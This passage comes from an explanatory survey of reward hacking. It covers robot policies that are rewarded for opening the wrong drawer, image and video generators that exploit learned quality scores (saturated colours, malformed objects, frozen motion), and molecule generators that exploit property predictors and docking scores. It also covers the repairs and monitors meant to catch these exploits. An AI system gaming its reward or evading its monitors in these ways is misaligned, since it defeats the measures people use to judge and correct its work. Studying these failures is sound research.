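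Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. In the second drawer experiment, training with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked about as well. However, the classifier needed 384 labels for this task, and a general reward model is supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

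The most successful label-free repair changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, the procedure restored the scene at each of the eight frames, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. The robot and the named object kept their recorded positions. If the robot had opened the upper drawer when the instruction did not name it, the new video showed the arm moving while the drawer stayed closed, so there was little to reward.

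This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. The table shows the outcomes after training:

| Drawer policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Robometer | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| True completion | 32% | 16% | 52% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31% | 16% | 53% |
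| Robometer, rendered again without moving anything | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| Robometer, zero if another drawer moved | 5% | 6% | 89% |

Putting the other drawers back gave almost the same result as training on true completion. Rendering the scene again without moving anything did not help, so the benefit came from moving the drawers. In the first stacking arrangement, putting the decoy back eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired drawer policies succeeded about as often as the unrepaired ones but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%.

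The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. A robot that trains only in the real world can't return its surroundings to an earlier state, although it can use a policy trained in simulation. The instruction also has to name every object the robot should move.

A seemingly simpler version of the same idea set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, and it failed badly. Such movement accompanied wrong-drawer failures, but the starting policy also nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so 85 of the 88 lost their reward. Training then cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

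### Did a repair lead to a new exploit?

Luo and colleagues did not report a new exploit, and their measurements make a large one unlikely for the repair that put objects back. The Robometer runs with and without this repair had the same starting policy and amount of training, so they allow a controlled comparison. The repair reduced wrong-drawer failures by 8.3 points and increased successes by 4.1, so other failures rose by about 4 points. Training on true completion left about the same share of other failures, so the rise seems to come from some attempts returning to ordinary failure.

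The repair hides whatever happens to unnamed objects, so the robot loses nothing by disturbing them and could also have done so more often. Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer further, including successful ones, and found a rise of 4.7 points, close to the 5.0-point rise with true completion. They did not report a similar count for other disturbances, such as hitting the cabinet.

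A smaller exploit could still have gone unnoticed, because "other failure" covers everything from a missed handle to a half-open drawer. One reason to check is that the repaired policies' average Robometer score rose by 0.127, about twice the 0.062 rise with true completion, although the two groups had almost identical outcomes. The extra score may reflect drawers that opened further or more visibly, or some habit that Robometer rewards and the three categories don't record. Nobody has tested whether the repair made such a habit more common, so there is no evidence of relocation.

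The rule that set the reward to zero is more suspicious. It gave most successful attempts no reward, but an attempt that left the other drawers alone kept its Robometer score even if the middle drawer stayed shut. The policy may have learned to avoid the cabinet. Other failures rose from 352 to 458 out of 512, which fits that explanation, but this was a single run and Luo and colleagues did not describe what the robot did in those attempts.

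Replacing one reward model with another left the same exploit in place. Robometer's training included mismatched instructions, and Liang and colleagues found it more reliable than RoboReward when a robot might pick up the wrong object. But in Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the two models increased wrong-drawer failures by nearly the same amount.

Policies trained with Gumbsch and colleagues' rewritten instructions still did worse than policies trained on the true reward in several simulated tasks. The gap could come from the reward model's failure to recognise some successes, or from new false positives that appeared only during training. Gumbsch and colleagues did not separate these two possible causes.

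## How do image and video generators exploit learned measures of quality?

An image generator can easily produce pictures unlike anything in its reward model's training data because it sets every pixel itself, whereas a robot has to move objects to change what its camera sees.

### The scores and how a generator learns from them

Many learned scores build on CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and compares them. An aesthetic predictor is a small network that uses CLIP's numbers for a picture to estimate how attractive people would find it. HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are versions of CLIP retrained on people's choices between pictures, and they can rely on the same kinds of shortcuts as other image classifiers. Object detectors such as Grounding DINO check whether the objects named in the prompt appear in the picture. Question-answering models estimate,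 for example, the probability that the picture matches the prompt.

Engineers can train a generator on these scores in two ways, one of which is reinforcement learning. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action, but only the finished picture gets a score, so training usually gives every step the same reward. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that this encourages shortcuts. The image is still mostly noise in the early steps, which have little to do with the final score, while late steps can change only details, which training then exaggerates.

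The other way uses the fact that the scorer is itself a neural network. If a generator with weights $\theta$ produces picture $x_\theta$ for prompt $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta, z) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, r(x_\theta, z)$$

Some methods train an image generator using the gradient of the score, which gives how much each pixel change would raise the score. This gradient includes changes that the scorer overvalues. DRaFT, a 2023 method of this kind, sometimes produced less varied pictures with patterns specific to the reward. Later researchers suspected that reinforcement learning would be safer because it uses only the score, not its gradient.

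### What each reward distorted

Reinforcement learning had similar problems. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture one token at a time, for about 3,000 steps. They used four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, both together, and ORM, a question-answering model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

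Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well and had vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colours. Most measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. Generators trained on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes built around the named objects. They improved on the rewards they were trained on but got worse on HPS and the aesthetic score.

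All four rewards also led to malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

A disagreement between two learned scores doesn't show which one is wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore also used a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rates each picture's realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with the prompt. GPT-4o wasn't used in the training, although it may also miss some flaws.

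On that benchmark, training with HPS improved the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro in aesthetic quality, realism and consistency. In the seven-billion-parameter version, it raised aesthetic quality from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The benchmark's weighted total fell from 0.469 to 0.451, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. The small model's pictures had similar faults, but they were so poor before training that they still improved overall.

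### Why the scores let malformed objects through

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one malformed picture for the same prompt. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right:

| Scorer | Sound picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
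| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (general quality) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

The low accuracies have different causes. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the malformed picture higher more often than chance would easily explain, so optimising for their scores could encourage such faults. HPS performed at about chance level. Grounding DINO was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it usually gave both pictures the same score. A detector still recognises a racket with a bent frame as a racket, so training on its scores does nothing to keep the frame straight.

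A policy can therefore produce malformed objects even if the reward doesn't favour them. They may be a side effect of optimising for colour or easily detected objects with a reward that ignores shape. This makes them weaker evidence of exploitation than the saturated colours, which HPS seems to reward directly.

### Combining rewards

If each scorer misses something different, adding a second should catch some of what the first misses, but it could also shift the optimisation towards a feature that both score too highly.

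Adding the detector to HPS improved consistency with the prompt, which a detector can check, from 0.30 to 0.32 in the small model and from 0.42 to 0.48 in the large one. But the colours were still saturated and the objects still malformed. Hong and colleagues did not count how many scenes became barer, the change to expect if the detector had introduced its own distortion.

They then built a penalty for malformed objects, called ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

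$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}} + p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

An automatic search rewrote the question until the answers separated sound pictures from malformed ones in a set of about 200 examples. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the 202 pairs, although this tuning gave it an advantage over the other scorers. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings after training with and without it:

| Reward | Realism, small model | Aesthetic, small model | Realism, large model | Aesthetic, large model |
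|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
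| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Realism rose in every comparison. With HPS in the small model, it rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The aesthetic rating may have fallen because of a new exploit, because of a real trade-off between realism and beauty, or because the earlier rating was inflated.

Nothing in the ratings points to a new exploit. A lower aesthetic rating isn't a spurious feature that the generator has begun to produce.

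The penalty lowered the aesthetic rating by 0.06 to 0.09 in all four comparisons that included HPS, where HPS had pushed the rating up. In the four without HPS, the change ranged from a fall of 0.01 to a rise of 0.07. These results suggest that realism does not always come at the expense of beauty, and that much of the beauty lost in the HPS comparisons was saturated colour.

Two doubts remain. Adding a second reward reduces the influence of HPS, which might have made the colours less vivid even if the second reward had nothing to do with artefacts. People may also like some of the vivid colour that the penalty removed. Asking people to judge the two sets of pictures for beauty alone would help to resolve the second doubt.

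Developers of larger generators also add penalties one by one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes reward models that encouraged garbled text nobody had asked for and a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt requested a cartoon. A vision-language model can spot garbled text in a single picture, but to detect the drift it compares the picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt. Each exploit has its own penalty, which doesn't show that suppressing one led to the other. The same vision-language model also judges the pictures against a checklist for the main reward, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the reward and the penalties.

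*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists exploits including blank images, grid-like textures and gigantic lettering that satisfies a reward for legible text. 3D generators sometimes give an object several faces, because the scorer rates one flat view at a time and rewards a face in each.

### Does a more accurate scorer prevent hacking?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) suggests that generators mainly hack weak reward models. In its tests, CLIP correctly predicted people's choices between pictures 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer reward models, ICT and HP, were both correct 88% of the time. ICT mainly measures whether a picture matches its text, and HP measures general preference.

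Ba and colleagues then trained a generator with CLIP as the only reward. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. They interpret this as a conflict between matching the text and pleasing people.

The result also shows that accuracy alone doesn't make a model a good monitor. ICT and HP predict human choices equally well, but during this run the ICT score rose steadily while the HP score fell. ICT seems to score images too much like CLIP does to detect whatever lowered the HP score. A useful monitor has to make different mistakes from the reward model, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

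Ba and colleagues also blame the practice of pushing every prompt towards the same target. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the best achievable score varied considerably. Earlier methods minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $C$ is one constant for all prompts, $R_k$ is the score from scorer $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. As written, though, $C$ disappears from the gradient, so its value cannot affect training. The more plausible problem is that training never stops pushing. Once the pictures for an easy prompt are as good as they can be, only spurious features can raise the score further.

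One method gives each prompt its own target. It generates a batch of pictures and selects those that no other picture in the batch matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the other pictures' scores towards those of the selected ones. When a GPT-4o monitor detects early signs of collapse, the method removes the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons.

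To detect hacking without human raters, Ba and colleagues count how many pictures beat the baseline on every scorer and how many collapse, meaning they lose to it on every scorer. With four scorers, 17.1% of their pictures won on all four. The first count is a sensible test because an exploit has to fool every scorer to produce a win. The second can miss ordinary hacking, because a picture that exploits CLIP to raise its CLIP score but gets worse on the other three scorers doesn't count as a collapse.

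### Why video rewards favour stillness

Video adds motion, which is easy to measure and easy for a generator to remove. When a generated person runs, the limbs can bend wrongly or merge, but a person who barely moves gives the generator few chances to make such mistakes. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that people labelling videos tend to prefer slow clips without visible faults to lively clips with some. Stillness therefore correlates with quality in the training data, and a reward model can learn to reward stillness itself.

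Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested this with edited videos whose motion they reduced by known amounts. From each original they made one version that showed every second frame twice, one that showed every fourth frame four times, and one that froze on the first frame. They then scored all four:

| Scorer | A version with less motion came first | Original beat the mildest version | Original beat the frozen version |
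|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of fit, fidelity and smoothness | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% | 11% | 7% |
| Scoring at random | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Three of the four candidates had less motion than the original, so random scores would put one of them first 75% of the time. Against that baseline, VideoScore and VideoReward's overall score are closer to being insensitive to the amount of motion than to being biased against it. VideoReward's motion-quality score is strongly biased towards stillness, apparently because it treats the absence of jerky movement as good movement. In a study with 25 human raters, by contrast, 96% of about 150 votes favoured the original over the mildest version.

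### Losing motion in training

Li and colleagues next trained a video editor by passing gradients through the composite score. In clips that already had real motion, motion fell by 61%, while a measure of how well the video matched its text improved. People overwhelmingly preferred the moving originals, which is good evidence that the editor exploited the score.

On a second generator, the same composite increased motion by 19% instead of reducing it, while VideoScore cut motion by 42%. These comparisons used only about six and eight source videos, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss of motion; selection can't favour frozen clips if the generator never produces any.

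Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, followed the decline over time. Their reward model scored a video's compressed internal representation, which saves the cost of producing the full frames. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test clips with clear movement, and VBench, a standard set of video tests, measures it separately from the reward:

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
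|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The subject became more consistent as the clips stopped moving, so an engineer who checked only consistency would have approved the result. This run included a term that tied the generator to real videos. Without that term, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

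Su and colleagues also refitted the reward model on the generator's latest outputs throughout training, which should correct exploits as they appear. At first the videos moved more than before training, with a dynamic degree of 89.7 at step 300, but this fell to 19.4 by step 750. Refitting delayed the exploit, and motion collapsed sooner when the generator learned faster. Their full method also pulls the generator's internal features towards those of well-rated real videos, and stops rewarding a clip once it scores as highly as a real one. With this method, dynamic degree was 86.7 at step 600, although image quality was 64.4, below its starting value.

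Not every learned video reward has this effect. *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) used VideoReward to select examples for preference training, and both image quality and dynamic degree improved. The scorer's flaws may matter less when it is only used to choose between examples than when a generator optimises against it directly.

### What happened when motion earned reward

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, compared three reward mixtures on the same generator. VideoAlign scores fit to the text, motion quality and visual quality. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS, and it replaced the visual-quality score in the second and third mixtures:

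| Reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3, plus motion | 75.00 | 84.13 |

Optimizing for VideoAlign nearly eliminated movement from the videos, even though one part of its score is supposed to measure motion quality. Replacing its visual-quality score with HPSv3 improved the overall result by more than nine points but left the videos almost still. Switching scorers also failed to remove the exploit in the case of the two robot reward models and the wrong drawer.

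The added motion reward is a formula. It uses RAFT, a network that estimates how far each pixel moves between frames, and averages the movement $m_k$ of the fastest 5% of pixels in each of eight pairs of neighbouring frames:

$$R_{\mathrm{motion}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right)$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on the resolution. Motion faster than $\tau$ earns no extra reward, which removes one obvious way to exploit the formula. But only 5% of the pixels have to move, so a video could get the full reward with a small patch of fast motion.

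The jump to 75.00 shows that the generator learned to satisfy the formula. The score isn't an independent check of motion, because VBench also computes dynamic degree from RAFT's estimates.

The higher overall score is less informative than it looks, too. VBench gives dynamic degree half the weight of each of the six other quality measures, and quality makes up four-fifths of the total. A rise of 69.44 points in dynamic degree therefore adds

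$$69.44 \times \frac{0.5}{6.5} \times 0.8 \approx 4.3$$

points by itself. The total rose by only 3.7, so the other measures together took away about half a point.

The final generator scored 97.3 for lack of flicker, down from 98.9 before training, while its image quality score rose from 54.8 to 72.0. This small drop could be the first sign of a new exploit, but a more ordinary explanation is that the videos move more. Still videos get nearly perfect scores for lack of flicker, and any movement lowers them. Counting small fast-moving patches in videos from generators trained with and without the motion reward would help distinguish these explanations.

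Choi and colleagues used a stricter motion formula for a second generator, which animates a given picture. It subtracts the typical movement across the frame, so that camera movement is rewarded less, and it gives no reward for movement that is too slow or too fast. Dynamic degree rose from 64.6 to 72.4 with their own training method, but fell to 47.6 and 51.2 with two other methods that used the same rewards. Rewarding motion therefore doesn't guarantee it, since the other rewards still favour static video. At a higher resolution, dynamic degree fell slightly even with their own method, from 54.1 before training to 49.2.

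Li and colleagues added a hand-written motion term to a learned reward, and motion overshot. It rose by 52% when they optimised the starting noise of individual videos and by 12% when they retrained the editor. They then built a reward model that also takes the differences between neighbouring frames as input. Its training examples included videos with reduced motion and videos with fake motion created by randomly shifting and rotating each frame. The model never preferred a version with less motion in the four-way test, and training on it changed motion by only 1% and 9% on the two generators.

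Leaving out the fake-motion examples repaired the model only partly. It still rejected videos with reduced motion, but it preferred a real video to a shaking one only 53% of the time, about chance. Li and colleagues say that such a model rewards motion of any kind, but the figure shows only that it can't tell real motion from shaking. They tested only the scorer, so it is unknown whether a generator trained on it would learn to produce shaking videos.

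*Wan-R1* (2026) describes training a video generator to show an agent finding its way through a maze, with a vision-language model judging whether the agent had solved it. The generator learned to exploit the judge by showing the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, which the judge scored highly. Rewards that checked the path itself led to stable training.

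## How do molecule and protein designs exploit learned property predictors?

A person can judge a picture or a video in seconds, but chemists have to make a molecule before they can test it. Most studies of automated molecular design therefore have no independent measure of whether their designs work. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026) found that most papers on new methods evaluate molecules only with computed scores. Papers in this field often report strange molecules with high scores but rarely prove that they don't work.

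### How a generator searches for molecules

A generator proposes molecules, a program scores them, and the generator shifts towards those that score highly. Many generators write molecules as text. In SMILES, a common notation, ethanol is written as CCO. A language model trained on known molecules can write new ones character by character. Other generators start from a population of molecules, change or recombine their parts, and keep the highest-scoring results.

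A score from a property predictor is a learned reward. Researchers train the predictor on assay results, such as how strongly each of several hundred molecules blocked an enzyme. The predictor's input is often a fingerprint of each molecule, a list of bits that record which small groups of atoms are present. A group that happened to be common among the active molecules in the training data can raise the score even if it does not help a molecule bind.

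A docking program instead fits the molecule into a three-dimensional model of the protein and estimates from their shapes and contacts how tightly the two would bind. Developers may have tuned some of the program's constants to fit measurements, but the score comes mainly from simplified physics. Exploits of docking scores, and of hand-written formulas for properties such as ease of synthesis, therefore show that a search can hack a chemical proxy, but not that a model learned a spurious feature from data.

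According to van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, the most accurate binding simulations can take days of computing per molecule. Ghugare, Miret and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers*, docked 1,000 molecules in 130 seconds on 12 processors. A search that scores tens of thousands of molecules therefore has to use docking, which is faster but less accurate.

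### Does disagreement between predictors reveal an exploit?

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) looked for failures that the usual performance measures miss. For each of three proteins, they divided molecules with known activity into two halves and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. The first forest learned from one half and supplied the reward for the search. The second learned from the same half with a different random seed, and the third learned from the other half. These two were controls and did not influence the search.

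With all three proteins and all three generators, the reward rose well above both control scores, and sometimes a control score fell. Renz's team concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one particular forest or of the data it was trained on. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the gap was larger for the forest trained on the other half, which suggests that quirks of the data mattered more than the seed.

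This conclusion assumes that the forests score ordinary molecules similarly. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) tested the assumption by holding out a tenth of the data, adding close chemical relatives of the held-out molecules, and scoring them all with the three forests. The scores differed even though no generator had optimised these molecules. Among the molecules that the first forest scored highest, the third forest's scores differed from the first's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first forest scored below 0.2 on the third.

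Selecting on a noisy score produces this result, because the molecules that score highest on one forest do so partly by luck. The forests were very noisy. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active, so each forest learned from about 20 active examples.

Langevin and colleagues then worked out what control scores to expect if the generator did nothing worse than pick high scorers. Let $P_t(s)$ be the share of molecules with reward $s$ at step $t$ of the search, and let $P(c \mid s)$ be the share of held-out molecules with reward $s$ that have control score $c$. The expected share of molecules with control score $c$ is

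$$P_t(c) = \sum_s P(c \mid s)\,P_t(s)$$

The observed control scores never fell below the range that should contain 95% of molecules. But this range describes individual molecules, while the trajectories are averages, which vary much less, so a moderate extra shortfall could have gone unnoticed.

Langevin and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, with two tasks in which the forests agreed on held-out molecules. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. In the other, they used more trees and required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch, which makes a forest less sensitive to single examples. They also started the search from held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large database. The gap nearly disappeared, although the new starting point may explain some of that.

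The evidence favours Langevin's reading of the gap. The generator can't have caused a disagreement that existed before optimisation, so the gap alone doesn't establish exploitation. But a small gap doesn't rule it out. All three forests used the same type of fingerprint, and a molecule that they all overrate equally produces no gap. Even in the two tasks where the scores agreed, one generator produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which few chemists would consider as drugs. These molecules may have exploited an error that the forests shared, but nobody measured their activity.

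Renz's team recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This is still sensible, because further gains in reward are then probably worthless, whatever the cause. However, the data set aside for the control forest can't be used to train the reward model, which is a serious drawback when only 40 molecules are active.

### Chains, rings and halogens

The clearest exploits involve computed scores. One long-standing benchmark rewards a high logP and subtracts penalties for features such as difficult synthesis. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) points out that a very long carbon chain scores very highly on this benchmark. Most of the generators tested there learned to repeat one pattern many times.

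In *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018), the search exploited two parts of such a score together. It added as many aromatic rings (flat, stable rings such as benzene) as it could, which raised logP but made the molecules look hard to synthesise. It then attached many halogen atoms, such as chlorine, which brought the synthesis score back up. The total score was about ten times as high as before, but the molecules did not look like realistic candidates.

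Docking scores have a similar weakness. Liu and Liu cite analyses showing that scores from Vina, a widely used docking program, correlate strongly with molecular size and improve when a generator adds atoms. More atoms can make more contacts with the protein, but the program underestimates how much the added atoms also weaken binding, for example because a long chain loses flexibility when it binds.

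van den Broek and colleagues demonstrated this by running a standard generator with docking as its only reward. The best-scoring molecules shared a core with long, flexible carbon chains that reached out to touch another part of the protein. Such chains make a molecule harder to synthesise and less likely to behave well in the body.

Ghugare and colleagues trained three kinds of network to generate molecules that dock well with five proteins. The simplest, a fully connected network, got unusually high rewards by generating long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms. The researchers suspect that this network finds local loopholes in the score more easily than the others, which are better suited to learning the structure of a whole molecule. If so, generators with different architectures can exploit the same reward to different degrees.

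These molecules are good examples of exploitation even without an assay, because they fail requirements that chemists can check on paper. They are weaker evidence about binding, since a long chain may bind well and still make a useless drug.

### What the generators did after a correction

In the halogen case, added terms weakened the exploit but didn't eliminate it. The researchers increased the penalty for difficult synthesis and weakly tied the search to known molecules. The new molecules had fewer aromatic rings than before, but the search still tended to add rings, and halogens remained more common than in ordinary molecules. The researchers didn't identify a new exploit that replaced the original.

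Ghugare and colleagues replaced their docking reward with a product:

$$r = \frac{-\mathrm{DS}}{20} \times \mathrm{QED} \times \frac{10-\mathrm{SA}}{9}$$

DS is the docking score, where more negative means tighter binding. QED estimates from 0 to 1 how much a molecule resembles known drugs, and SA runs from 1 (easy to synthesize) to 10 (very difficult). The new reward seemed robust at first, because training barely raised it above the level of the pretrained networks. Ghugare and colleagues then allowed ten times as many molecules. All the generators improved, but those pretrained on three large random samples of molecules now produced unrealistic structures with docking scores below −20. They don't report this for the generators pretrained on two curated collections.

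The formula itself leaves room for this, since nothing limits the docking term. The table compares two made-up molecules:

| Molecule | DS | QED | SA | Reward | Reward with docking term capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | −10 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Unrealistic | −25 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

An extreme docking score can pay for poor drug-likeness and harder synthesis. With a cap, the realistic molecule wins.

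The unrealistic molecules appeared after the carbon–nitrogen chains, but this doesn't establish relocation, because the two findings came from different types of network and different search budgets. The second exploit may also have been available all along under the plain docking reward. Nobody refitted any part of the score, so absorbed credit is impossible here, and any shift would have to be redistributed behaviour.

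Ghugare and colleagues also report that a KL penalty towards the pretrained generator did not help. However, they judged this by the reward, and a penalty that prevented exploitation would likely lower the reward.

To discourage the long chains, van den Broek and colleagues recommend capping the docking score or dividing it by the number of non-hydrogen atoms. They also recommend penalising flexible bonds and long carbon chains. Their case study covers only the uncorrected run, so it doesn't show how the generator would respond to these changes.

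Dividing a docking score by molecule size could drive the search towards tiny fragments that bind too weakly to be useful. For example, if a fragment of 10 atoms docks at −6 and a drug-sized molecule of 30 atoms docks at −10.5, the plain score favours the larger molecule, but the score per atom favours the fragment (0.60 against 0.35). A stronger length correction caused the same kind of reversal in the mathematics policies described earlier, which went from shortening their answers to padding them. Subtracting the typical docking score for a molecule's size would be safer, because the correction would then favour neither small nor large molecules among ordinary ones.

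To test for relocation, a study would run matched searches with and without the size correction, count chains, rings, halogens and other suspicious features in the resulting molecules, and measure binding for a sample from each set. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Keeping every predictor within its range

Another approach restricts the search to molecules similar to those each predictor was trained on, whereas Laidlaw's penalties limit distance from a reference policy. A drug has to meet several requirements, and each predictor may have been trained on a different set of molecules. Limits that are too strict exclude every molecule, but loosening them too far makes the predictions unreliable.

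Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a method called DyRAMO that searches for suitable limits. It measures similarity by comparing fingerprints. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of bits set in both fingerprints divided by the number set in at least one. For each property $i$, let $s_i$ be a new molecule's similarity to its closest match in that predictor's training data, and let $\rho_i$ be the minimum allowed. The reward is

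$$R = \begin{cases}\left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every } i\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ rates the predicted property from 0 to 1 and $w_i$ is its weight. Because the ratings multiply, one very poor property spoils the whole score.

The method then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a minimum similarity for each property.
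2. Run a complete molecular search with that reward.
3. Multiply the average reward of the best 10% of molecules by a score for how strict the limits were.

Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results to choose the next limits. Three properties with 80 possible limits each give 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tried 40, choosing the first ten at random. Its combined score reached about 0.38, while purely random choices stayed between 0 and 0.2.

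Yoshizawa and colleagues used it to design drugs that block EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through membranes. The chosen limits were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, respectively. The molecules had good predicted values, and many contained quinazoline, a double-ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without limits, the search also found molecules with high predicted values, but they were unlike anything in the training data.

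The researchers call the unrestricted result reward hacking. The predictions are unreliable because the molecules are far from the training data, but some of the molecules might still work, and no new assays settled the question. The quinazoline is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that requires similarity to molecules tested against EGFR tends to produce their typical structures even if the predictor has learned nothing about why they bind.

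Two retrospective tests are more informative. When the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, DyRAMO rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. They later removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, and the search found some known EGFR inhibitors among the removed molecules. In past experiments, these had blocked half of EGFR's activity at concentrations of roughly 10 to 100 nanomolar, which is fairly potent. So the restricted search can find molecules that work, but the rediscoveries don't measure how many of its other designs would fail.

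Similarity limits also leave some exploits open. If a useless group of atoms was common among active molecules in the training data, a generator can add it and stay well within the limit. Yoshizawa and colleagues mention another problem, activity cliffs, where a tiny change in structure causes a large change in activity. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the limits had to be low, so the method gives less protection when a design has more requirements.

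### Rewarding confident predictions

Conformal prediction estimates how far to trust each prediction. In *Confidence is the key*, van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues (2026) applied it to cyclic peptides, ring-shaped chains of amino acids that could reach drug targets inside cells if they passed through the cell membrane. They trained a classifier on artificial-membrane permeability measurements for 6,876 peptides. The classifier recognised 90% of permeable peptides, but its balanced accuracy of 78% implies that it misclassified about a third of impermeable ones as permeable.

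Conformal prediction compares each new peptide with a calibration set of peptides whose labels are known. $P_1$ is the share of permeable calibration peptides that fit the label "permeable" no better than the new one does. $P_0$ is the corresponding share for "impermeable". A prediction counted as confidently permeable if $P_1$ was above 0.2 and $P_0$ was below 0.2. If both are high, the classifier can't tell which class the peptide belongs to, and if both are low, the peptide resembles neither class.

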